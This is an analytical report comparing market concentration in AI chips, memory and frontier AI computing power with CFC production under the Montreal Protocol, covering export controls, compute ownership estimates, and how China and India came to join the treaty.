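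*Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that SK Hynix told investors its lead in yield, quality and customer trust was impossible to copy quickly. Later events suggest that this is true for outsiders but much less so for Samsung. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred these figures from regional export statistics. TrendForce had reported in June that SK Hynix was having trouble with the data signals of HBM4, the newest generation, which had delayed customers' approval.

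SK Hynix's trouble also shows why new suppliers are slow to enter the market. A maker has to stack many thin chips without ruining any, then satisfy Nvidia or another designer that the stack works with its processor. Even the market leader can lose months at that stage. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the ordinary memory (DRAM) market from 4 to 10 per cent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but Counterpoint's HBM figures include no Chinese supplier.

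Memory has also become the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52 to 63 per cent between early 2024 and late 2025. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines, so expanding memory supply also depends on ASML.

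### Counting suppliers

On market shares alone, every one of these markets is far more concentrated than CFC production was:

| Product | Able firms | Largest share (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Advanced chip manufacture | 3 | about 90 | 8,100–8,200 |
| High-end AI accelerators (design) | 5 or more | about 80 | 6,400–6,800 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | 50 | 3,913 |
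| CFCs in 1986, by company | 15 or more | 15–25 | 820–1,230 |

The order of the rows is a misleading guide to chokepoints. Accelerator design has a much higher index than memory, but customers who cannot buy from Nvidia can turn to several other designers, and new ones keep appearing. If all three memory makers refuse a customer, it has no other supplier.

Belfield writes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, and compares this with the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, agrees on which nuclear-related goods need a licence. Its list includes dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses, and each of these has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield adds that the chip companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement would need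 few active participants. A basic register of advanced chips could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets the whole range of nuclear goods against the narrowest steps in the chip chain. Counting manufacturers also does not measure how hard it would be to become one. A country that fails to buy a special valve or pressure gauge may be able to make a cruder one that is good enough. Belfield's better evidence is that several companies have kept near-monopolies with high profit margins even though others have tried to compete with them. High margins normally attract competitors, so when they fail to do so for decades, something other than price is keeping competitors out.

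### The case for governing through chips

Sastry and colleagues were the first to argue in full that governments should use computing power to govern AI. Their argument starts from four properties of computing power. Large training runs are easy to detect because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The owner of a chip can exclude others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Chips are easy to count and measure. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply of chips.

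The paper rates the other ingredients of AI on the same four properties, and only computing power scores high on all of them. A trained model scores high only on concentration, and low on how easily anyone can detect or measure it. On this assessment, having few developers would not make their models easy to control once the models exist. Chips matter because governments can act on them before then.

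Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for that opportunity. Governments could learn who is training large models, for example through an international register of chips. They could influence who gets computing power and for what. They could enforce rules, for instance by limiting how many chips can work together or by requiring several parties to approve a large training run. The researchers warn that such measures could invade privacy and concentrate power, and recommend exempting small-scale computing. They also expect restrictions to encourage smuggling, evasion and "decoupling", in which countries build separate supply chains.

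The foundry market has become more concentrated since 2024. TSMC and Samsung together had 74.3 per cent of it in the figures that Sastry and colleagues cite, and now have 78.4 per cent, nearly all of which is TSMC's. TSMC's share of advanced manufacture is about 90 per cent, as it was in 2020, although the older figure covers a wider set of processes. Accelerator design has become less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at more than 90 per cent, while Koh's article puts its share of high-end AI chips at around 80 per cent. These two markets are not identical, but the growth of Google's TPUs also suggests that concentration has fallen.

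Policy has changed less than the market. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a new US order in January 2025 revoked the one requiring developers to report large training runs. Ansari also says that the devices a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chip that count its calculations, are the least developed. One estimate Ansari cites allows 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years to install them in enough data centres, so work begun in spring 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari argues that the period in which concentrated chipmaking makes such control possible is shrinking, and could be about as short as the time needed to prepare for it.

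### Export controls on chipmaking equipment

Governments have already used these chokepoints, though to hold back a rival rather than to enforce a treaty. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government, under US pressure, has not licensed a sale. In October 2022 the United States imposed much broader controls, which restricted exports of accelerators and of equipment for making advanced chips, and barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants without a licence.

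American export controls were not enough on their own, because for many steps other than EUV lithography, a Chinese factory that lost its American supplier could look for a Japanese or Dutch one. The United States therefore needed Japan and the Netherlands to impose controls too. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September. The three countries took almost a year to fill this gap, even though they are close allies. In December 2024 the United States added HBM and more types of equipment to its controls.

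The ban on EUV machines has held, but it has only made advanced chip production in China slower and more expensive, not prevented it. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made by repeated exposures on DUV machines. The controls also led Chinese companies to stockpile the equipment they could still buy. This contributed to the rise in China's share of ASML's revenue from about 14 per cent in 2022 to about 36 per cent in 2024, but some of the increase came from older orders that ASML delivered while demand elsewhere was weak.

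The effect of the new US limits is easier to see in memory. Epoch estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, when the United States announced the limits. The Chinese market then effectively closed. Chinese companies had used some advance warning to stockpile, but three suppliers in two allied countries could still turn away a major buyer almost completely.

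The export controls did not reduce world production of HBM. American designers were increasing their orders at the same time, and by the second half of 2025 they were taking nearly all of the supply. The controls were meant to change who received the memory, and they did. The Montreal Protocol was meant to reduce production of CFCs everywhere, and nobody has yet used a chokepoint in the chip supply chain for that purpose.

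Belfield wrote in 2024 that the export controls had mostly succeeded, that smuggling was small, and that a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. SMIC's revenue grew by 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company is close to overtaking Samsung as the second-largest foundry. The controls may have contributed to this growth, and to CXMT's, because Chinese customers have lost access to some foreign products. But China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. Much of what both companies sell is also well behind the frontier, so their growth is weak evidence that anyone is about to replace ASML or TSMC.

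### Whose power it is

A chokepoint gives power to the governments with jurisdiction over the supplier. The Netherlands can license ASML's exports, and the United States also has influence over ASML, partly because the company makes its light sources in California. A treaty organisation would have no such power unless these governments used theirs on its behalf.

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement depends on suppliers selling advanced chips only to countries with certified regulation. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, it would let any country escape the restrictions by joining. Belfield acknowledges that existing export controls offer China no such route, and that an agreement would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in dividing countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates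 might object to this division. Belfield also thinks that an international AI agency would more likely form without China.

The plan is weakest where the countries that host the suppliers would have to restrain themselves. Most leading AI developers are American, so limiting them through the chip supply would require the United States to use its leverage against its own companies, or the Netherlands or Taiwan to act against a government they depend on for security. Chokepoints make it easier to enforce rules on importers but do little to make the strongest AI power accept rules.

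Cutting a country off at a chokepoint also gives it a reason to develop an alternative, as Sastry and colleagues warned. How much this matters depends on the production step. Customers found other packaging companies within a few years, but ASML has had no competitor in EUV since chipmakers adopted it, so a threat to withhold EUV machines could stay credible for a long time. The threat is strongest before anyone carries it out, because a country that still expects to buy the machines has less reason to spend tens of billions of dollars developing its own.

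The CFC industry had no single supplier like ASML, and the Montreal Protocol's trade ban put little pressure on countries with their own plants. India and China could stay out of the Protocol, which gave richer countries a strong reason to set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990. The United States and its allies have not had to offer China anything comparable to keep it from getting EUV machines, because they can block sales without its consent. Blocking sales costs less than paying for cooperation, but it leaves China with no commitment about how it would use the machines if it learned to build them.

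## How few companies develop frontier AI and own its computing power

A limit on AI chips would affect the companies that buy or rent them. People often call these companies "the labs", a term that can refer to three overlapping groups:

- Developers train frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic are examples.
- Owners hold the chips. Oracle, for instance, owns about a million H100-equivalents and mainly rents them to others.
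- Potential developers do not train frontier models now, but they have enough chips to try, or could rent them.

Unlike DuPont, which owned its CFC plants, OpenAI and Anthropic train the strongest models on chips that almost all belong to someone else.

### Who owns the chips

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI, a research group, estimates ownership from sales. Nvidia has disclosed several times that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides this half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts' figures for 2024 imply that Meta provided 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's spending even as Meta invested heavily in AI, so Epoch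 raised its 2025 estimate to about 13 per cent. Epoch counts Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as owned by the companies that designed them.

On these estimates, according to Epoch AI, five American hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google alone about a quarter. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents:

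| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of world (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5 | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5 | 25 |

These five add up to an HHI of about 1,245. The other owners include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, national computing projects and research laboratories. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is smaller than any of the hyperscalers, and Chinese buyers together hold just over 5 per cent. If none of the other owners has more than Oracle, they can add at most about 140 points, so the index lies between roughly 1,245 and 1,390. The estimated HHI for CFC producers in 1986 was 820 to 1,230. Measured by company, ownership of AI computing power is only slightly more concentrated than CFC production was.

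Ownership of AI computing power is far more concentrated than CFC production was when companies are grouped by country. The five hyperscalers are all American, and their combined 71% share alone contributes about 5,040 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index for CFC production was 1,395 by country, or about 2,780 with the European Community counted as one producer. American companies keep some of their chips in other countries, whose governments also have authority over the buildings that house them.

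All these figures are approximate. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Google runs from 4.25 to 5.85 million H100-equivalents, enough to move the index by about 200 points in either direction. The totals exclude chips smuggled into China and include some in storage or awaiting installation. Epoch AI earlier put the five hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent, so the size of the share is less certain than its rise. The rise may not continue, since Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026.

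### What the developers use

OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own their chips but share them between their AI laboratories and the rest of the business. Ownership figures therefore reveal little about how much each developer has to work with. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, has separate estimates for the end of 2025, covering research, training and the running of finished models:

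| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the quality of the evidence varies by company. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. To convert that power into a number of chips, Epoch assumes that the data centres contain the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the estimate based on power.

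For Anthropic, Epoch relies on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Two Amazon sites built largely for Anthropic probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents alone, so a total above a million is plausible.

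The estimate for Google DeepMind is a chain of three factors:

4.98 million owned × 0.69 in operation × 0.46 used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The last factor is largely guesswork. Google has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, but some of that runs DeepMind's models for business customers, and some of the other half serves advertising and search. Epoch thinks DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 32 to 67 per cent. The share used by Meta's laboratory is also hard to estimate, because Meta uses roughly half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. The figure for SpaceXAI is the firmest, since its parent company SpaceX has published chip counts for its two large sites in Memphis. Epoch's documentation now has a slightly higher median of 635,000.

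OpenAI and DeepMind could therefore rank in either order, while Anthropic was almost certainly behind OpenAI. Epoch has not published a full set of estimates for 2026, but the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic has probably narrowed. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a cloud bill of about $6.8 billion for all of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Spending overstates how far Anthropic has caught up, because half of its third-quarter total went on more expensive short-term capacity. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026.

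### The index for developers

Among these five developers alone, the shares of computing power in use are 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10 per cent, which gives an HHI of about 2,220. That is high under the merger guidelines of the 1980s, but it mostly reflects Epoch's decision to cover five companies, since five equal companies would score 2,000.

A better comparison with CFCs includes everyone who uses AI chips. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, OpenAI had 11 per cent of them, and the five developers together contribute only about 325 points. Nobody has a full list of the other users, but if none of them is larger than OpenAI, they add at most about 670 points.

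| What is counted | Largest share (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| CFC production in 1986, by company | 15–25 | 820–1,230 |
| CFC production in 1986, by country | 29 | 1,395 |
| AI computing power, by owner | 25 | 1,245–1,390 |
| AI computing power, by owner's home country | at least 71 | at least 5,040 |
| AI computing power, by user | 11 | 325–1,000 |
| Computing power of the five developers only | 28 | 2,220 |

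Revenue is more concentrated than computing power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives annualised revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July and over $40 billion for OpenAI in August. It also cites an estimate of $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June. These figures give the two companies about 60 per cent of the market and an HHI of at least 1,900. Both results are somewhat too high, because the industry total predates the company figures and because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own share.

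### The ranking of American developers

For a rule aimed at the most capable models, who has the best models matters more than who has the most chips. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in early November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it days later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also lists these two at the top of the index, though neither did Epoch's own office work to the standard Epoch expects of employees.

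The previous generation was almost as close. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 166 points and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has 164. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so two points are about seven weeks of progress. OpenAI's model was ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's in software engineering. If either company paused, the other would reach the same level within a few months at most, so the pause would delay the frontier very little.

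Google ranks third among American developers, behind OpenAI and Anthropic. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first four places, led by GPT-6.2 Astra with 19.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 with 16.4. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came fifth with 10.9 per cent. Safety filters sometimes stop the leading models from attempting biology and cybersecurity tasks, so the real gap between them and Google may be larger.

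The gap looks smaller when measured in time. When the benchmark came out on 1 November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12 per cent. Google's best model of that month was therefore slightly behind one that Anthropic was already selling at the start of the month. This is a single benchmark, and Kan and colleagues admit that earlier in the year they wrongly predicted the demise of Google's models.

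Meta and SpaceXAI had no model in the top six, though each had hundreds of thousands of chips. There are thus two, three or five American frontier developers, depending on whether one counts only the leaders, adds Google, or judges by computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) also treats the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers in principle, because their models are competitive, but does not yet estimate their computing power.

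### Most of the computing power is elsewhere

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 38 per cent of the 16 million in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had similarly concluded in May that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five together probably used less than half.

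The five developers' share is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many chips were running. The total is about 16 million if chips start work one quarter after their sale, but only about 12 million if the delay is two quarters. The longer delay would raise the five developers' share to about half, or slightly less because it also reduces the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. Counting the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's models for their own customers would add a few percentage points.

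The remaining 10 million or so H100-equivalents are used for many kinds of work, most of which has nothing to do with frontier AI. Smaller developers train their own language models, and many companies run open-weight ones. Google and Meta use large models to rank advertisements and posts. Other users work on images, speech, biology and robotics.

But the chips that do this work could instead train large AI models. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 405B, then a frontier-scale model, on 16,000 H100s, using about twice as much computation as GPT-4 had needed. Those chips would make up one-thousandth of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Current frontier models take much more, though developers have published little about their training runs since early 2025. A rule that covered only the five developers would miss over 60 per cent of the hardware, and a small part of that would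 be enough to train a model that was at the frontier in 2024. The Montreal Protocol set national limits, so it left no such gap in the countries that joined.

A rule for the owners of computing power would cover more of it than a rule for developers. The five hyperscalers own 71 per cent, and two of them, Google and Meta, are also among the five developers. The rest is harder to regulate. Epoch counts dozens of smaller cloud companies, and projects that governments outside the United States support or help arrange made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

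### Who else could train a frontier model

If SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100-equivalents are enough hardware for a frontier developer, then Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also own enough to become one. CoreWeave probably owned more than xAI did at the end of 2025. Microsoft and Amazon already train large models, although Epoch considers their laboratories much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. On hardware alone, the list of American companies that are or could be frontier developers therefore grows from five to about nine. The list would be longer if it included companies that could rent the hardware they need, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

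Companies that own chips are not always free to use them. Cloud companies often rent out capacity for several years at a time, so Oracle could not start a large training run immediately without breaking commitments to its customers. Chips also do not guarantee a good model. Anthropic probably had less computing power than DeepMind at the end of 2025 and still released stronger models in 2026. A newcomer would need researchers who know how to use the hardware, and the results of Meta and SpaceXAI suggest that money and chips do not quickly make up for a lack of other advantages. The amount of computing power a newcomer would need also depends on how fast methods improve.

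SpaceX shows how easily a company can move between the groups. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It later agreed to rent Google a similar amount from October. SpaceX still develops models, but it now also supplies two of its competitors. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's stock market filing, either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, beginning in January 2027 for the first agreement. A large amount of computing power could then pass from one company to another within a few months, without any new data centres or chips.

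This gives the chips' owners some power over developers. To stop Anthropic's training, a government could order Amazon, Google and SpaceX to withdraw the chips, and would not need Anthropic's cooperation. The order would also interrupt service to Anthropic's customers.

### Whether the leaders will absorb the rest

The finding that most computing power lies outside the frontier developers may soon be out of date. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what could follow if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent, quadruple their computing power every year, and the world's stock continues to triple:

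share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two developers' share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five. This result depends heavily on how fast the world's AI computing power grows. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds average growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, at which the share would take 3.6 years to double. But You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If growth in the whole stock slowed to that pace and the two developers' growth did not slow, their share would double in a year and a half.

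The founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicts faster concentration in the podcast interview *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026). He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about a third of the computing power that comes online in 2026, and expects them to have most of the world's by 2028 because they can outbid other customers. A megawatt of computing capacity costs roughly $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one.

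The estimate for 2026 fits Epoch's figures. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18 per cent of operating capacity at the end of 2025. If total capacity triples during 2026 and they take a third of the new capacity, they will finish the year with about 28 per cent. If the total keeps tripling each year, they would have to take about 53 per cent of everything installed in 2027 and 2028 to own or rent half of it by the end of 2028, as forecast.

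The leading AI developers might not be able to pay to quadruple their computing power every year. Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once these developers use most of the world's computing power, their computing power can grow only as fast as the industry's total. Epoch calculates that quadrupling it every year would then require annual investment to more than double each year, which it thinks would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

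If the two leaders owned a larger share of the hardware, a rule that named them would cover more of it, but the amount outside the rule could still grow. If the world's stock tripled every year until the end of 2028, it would reach about 430 million H100-equivalents. If half of that were outside the rule, it would still be more than 13 times the world's entire operating stock at the end of 2025.

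## How CFC production moved to China and India

Developing countries made about 5 per cent of the world's CFCs in 1986 and 70 per cent in 1997, two-thirds of it in China and India. World production fell by 85 per cent over the same period, so developing countries replaced little of the production that rich countries stopped.

### Share and volume

Displacement is the part of a cut in one place that reappears as extra production elsewhere:

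displacement = extra production elsewhere ÷ cut

Shares cannot measure it, because a country's share rises whenever other countries produce less, even if its own plants make nothing extra. UNEP published the volumes, in ODP tonnes. "Article 5 countries" are the developing countries to which Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gives extra time, and the totals omit Greece in both years:

| Producer | 1986 | 1997 | Change | Share 1986 (%) | Share 1997 (%) |
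|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11,540 | 50,324 | +38,784 | 1.1 | 31.9 |
| India | 2,202 | 23,658 | +21,456 | 0.2 | 15.0 |
| South Korea | 1,405 | 9,239 | +7,834 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Other Article 5 countries | 40,921 | 26,859 | −14,062 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
| All Article 5 countries | 56,068 | 110,080 | +54,012 | 5.3 | 69.8 |
| Industrialised countries | 1,002,183 | 47,541 | −954,642 | 94.7 | 30.2 |
| World | 1,058,251 | 157,621 | −900,630 | 100 | 100 |

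China and India added 60,240 ODP tonnes of CFC production, equal to 6.3 per cent of what the industrialised countries cut. The net increase across all Article 5 countries was 5.7 per cent of that cut, because production fell in Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and some others.

Closures in rich countries accounted for about three-quarters of the rise in the Article 5 countries' share of production from 5 to 70 per cent. If every Article 5 country had kept its production at the 1986 level, the group's share in 1997 would still have been 54 per cent.

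Errors in the early data make little difference. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, puts Chinese production in 1986 at only 4,500 tonnes. Even from that starting point, production growth in China and India would equal 7 per cent of the cut.

Even 6 per cent probably overstates how much the treaty displaced, since Chinese demand was growing anyway. China's use of CFCs rose by 21,839 ODP tonnes between 1986 and 1997, which accounts for more than half of its extra production. The rest replaced imports, which fell from 17,697 ODP tonnes, net of exports, to 753. India was different. It used only 6,703 of the 23,658 ODP tonnes it made in 1997 and exported the remainder. (Smuggled exports could distort both calculations, because a government that does not know about them counts them as domestic use.)

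In Article 5 countries as a group, consumption rose by only 7 per cent, while production almost doubled. These developing countries bought most of their CFCs from industrialised countries in 1986, but by 1997 they made most of their own. Manufacturing had moved, but it served customers who had already been using CFCs.

Displacement was much larger for the halons in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries cut their halon production by 185,259 ODP tonnes, while China alone added 33,996, equal to 18 per cent of that cut. China's share of world halon production rose from 6 per cent in 1986 to 90 per cent in 1997. World production still fell by 74 per cent.

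### Why new producers could enter

To make CFCs, a company treats fluorspar, a common mineral, with sulphuric acid to obtain hydrogen fluoride. It then reacts the hydrogen fluoride with carbon tetrachloride over a catalyst. Fluorine atoms replace one chlorine atom to give CFC-11, or two to give CFC-12:

CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl

CCl₄ + 2 HF → CCl₂F₂ + 2 HCl

Making CFCs requires hydrogen fluoride, which is poisonous and corrosive, but chemical companies in many countries knew how to handle it. The process dated from around 1930, so the original patents had expired decades before the Montreal Protocol.

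HFO-1234yf, a later refrigerant used in car air conditioners, is harder to make than CFCs. C2ES (2017), an American climate policy organisation, reported a price of about $75–80 a kilogram, ten times that of the chemical it replaces. It attributed the price to a small number of producers with small plants, a complex, multi-step process, and patents that kept others out. C2ES cited an estimate of $7.80 to $15.61 a kilogram for the cost of plant, materials, energy and maintenance. In the mid-1990s, a buyer could get CFC-12 in China for $2 a kilogram.

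The price of $2 a kilogram had to cover the plant, the raw materials and the labour, so the plant cannot have cost much per kilogram of output unless the Chinese state was absorbing large losses.

Most of the Chinese enterprises making ozone-depleting substances in the late 1980s were new, according to Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003). India had several makers, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OZONE* names four of the largest: Chemplast Sanmar, Gujarat Fluorochemicals, Mafatlal Industries and SRF.

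The treaty's limits on exporting CFC technology did little to stop new producers. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, the limits do not apply to exports to countries that have joined the treaty.

### The later schedule for developing countries

Growth in China and India was legal. Clark and Newman (2001), in *Unfinished Business*, a report for the Environmental Investigation Agency, set out the two CFC schedules as they stood after several revisions:

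| Step | Industrialised countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Partial cuts | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005, 85% by 2007 |
| Complete phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

Article 5 countries had fourteen more years than developed countries to make and use CFCs. Their baseline was also later, so a country that expanded production or use in the early 1990s had a higher limit afterward.

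The delay was meant to let poorer countries have refrigerators. The 1987 text, printed in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), allowed a developing country to postpone the controls "to meet its basic domestic needs". Plants in rich countries could also keep supplying those needs. In 1997 the industrialised countries still made 47,541 ODP tonnes of CFCs and used only half of them. The Netherlands was the largest of these producers, just ahead of Russia.

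To keep the delay, a country had to stay below the treaty's threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person, which was hardly a limit at all for countries as populous as China and India. With their 1997 populations, the two could have used:

(1,244 million + 966 million) × 0.3 kg ≈ 663,000 ODP tonnes a year

That is about 70 per cent of the cut that the industrialised countries made. In 1997, China used around 0.07 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person, and India used less than 0.01. Neither country was about to reach the limit, but they could have done a lot of damage without breaking any rule, so other governments wanted them to agree to stop by a set date.

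### Why China joined

China did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Its scientists had studied the ozone layer since 1984, and it had sent observers to a negotiating meeting in Rome in 1986, but its ministries disagreed about the treaty. Zhao interviewed many of the officials involved.

The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that China would have to import substitutes for CFCs and close its new plants. The State Planning Commission thought that China had neither the money nor the technology to replace CFCs, and that the treaty would slow economic growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the refrigerator makers, argued instead that giving up CFCs would do little economic harm once substitutes were available, and that China would lose its refrigerator exports if it stayed out of the treaty.

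This last argument depended on the treaty's trade rules. The ban on trade in CFCs themselves was a weak threat to China. Imports supplied 40 per cent of the CFCs that China used in 1991, according to Zhao and Ortolano, and within six years it needed hardly any imports. But Article 4 also provided for a ban on imports of products containing CFCs from non-members, and building more CFC plants would not have helped a Chinese refrigerator maker avoid that ban. Members had until 1992 to list the products, and the ban would follow within a year of the list taking effect. By 1994, members were also to consider a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics.

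The State Council, China's cabinet, asked the environmental agency to coordinate a study of costs and benefits. The ministries eventually agreed that China would join only if the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help. In 1989 Chinese delegates proposed an international fund at a meeting of treaty members in Helsinki.

China and India negotiated together for the fund. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay most of the cost, and that poor countries had to spend their own money on more urgent problems such as poverty and disease. Their stronger argument was that both countries could quickly increase their CFC production and use if they stayed out. China was already the largest producer and consumer in the developing world.

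China ratified in June 1991, a year after the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, and India joined in 1992.

The effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the trade rules. China had known about the trade bans since 1987 but held out for three years, then ratified within a year of getting the Fund. This supports Zhao and Ortolano's view that the Fund was the main incentive. But the ban on refrigerators had not yet begun, so China could safely wait for a better offer until about 1992. The interviews may also somewhat overstate the Fund's role, since many of the officials worked for the environmental agency, whose staff and influence grew with the Fund's money. Most likely the trade rules made permanent refusal unattractive, and the Fund determined when China ratified.

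### What the money bought

The Fund pays the incremental cost of a project, which is the difference between what the project costs and what the country would have spent on the same service using ozone-depleting substances. To qualify, a government has to write a national plan, set up an office to run it and report its progress every year. Chinese enterprises have received more than a billion dollars, over a third of the total, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site.

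For several years China made little progress. In 1996 its production of ozone-depleting substances was 94 per cent above the voluntary target it had set for that year, and its consumption was 65 per cent above target. The agency in Beijing had no experience of managing such projects, and until 1997 it left out the local environmental bureaus that normally enforce pollution rules. Industrial ministries could also gain by overstating how much their factories used, because higher figures could bring in more money.

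Refrigerator makers moved away from CFCs faster than foam makers, although the change was technically easier for foam makers. Zhao and Ortolano's earlier study, *Implementing the Montreal Protocol in China* (1999), attributes this partly to export markets and competition for customers. By July 1998, 27 of China's fewer than 40 refrigerator manufacturers had earned an environmental label for products with little or no CFC. Foam makers faced no comparable pressure from customers and were far more scattered. More than 1,000 small foam enterprises received nothing from the Fund, and many had never heard of it or of the need to reduce CFCs.

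China met its first binding deadline in 1999, when it used about 17 per cent less CFC than the freeze allowed and produced slightly less than its limit. Halon production, the worst case of displacement, fell that year to 44 per cent below its 1995–97 average. By then the government was issuing production quotas that shrank each year and using the Fund's money to pay halon makers to close production lines.

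### The black market

For several years, CFCs were banned in some countries but still cheap in others. Owners of older refrigerators and car air conditioners in America and Europe still needed CFC-12 for repairs because their equipment could not run on the replacements. Trade in recycled CFCs remained legal, so CFC-12 that cost $2 a kilogram in China sold for $35 in the European Union if the seller could pass it off as recycled.

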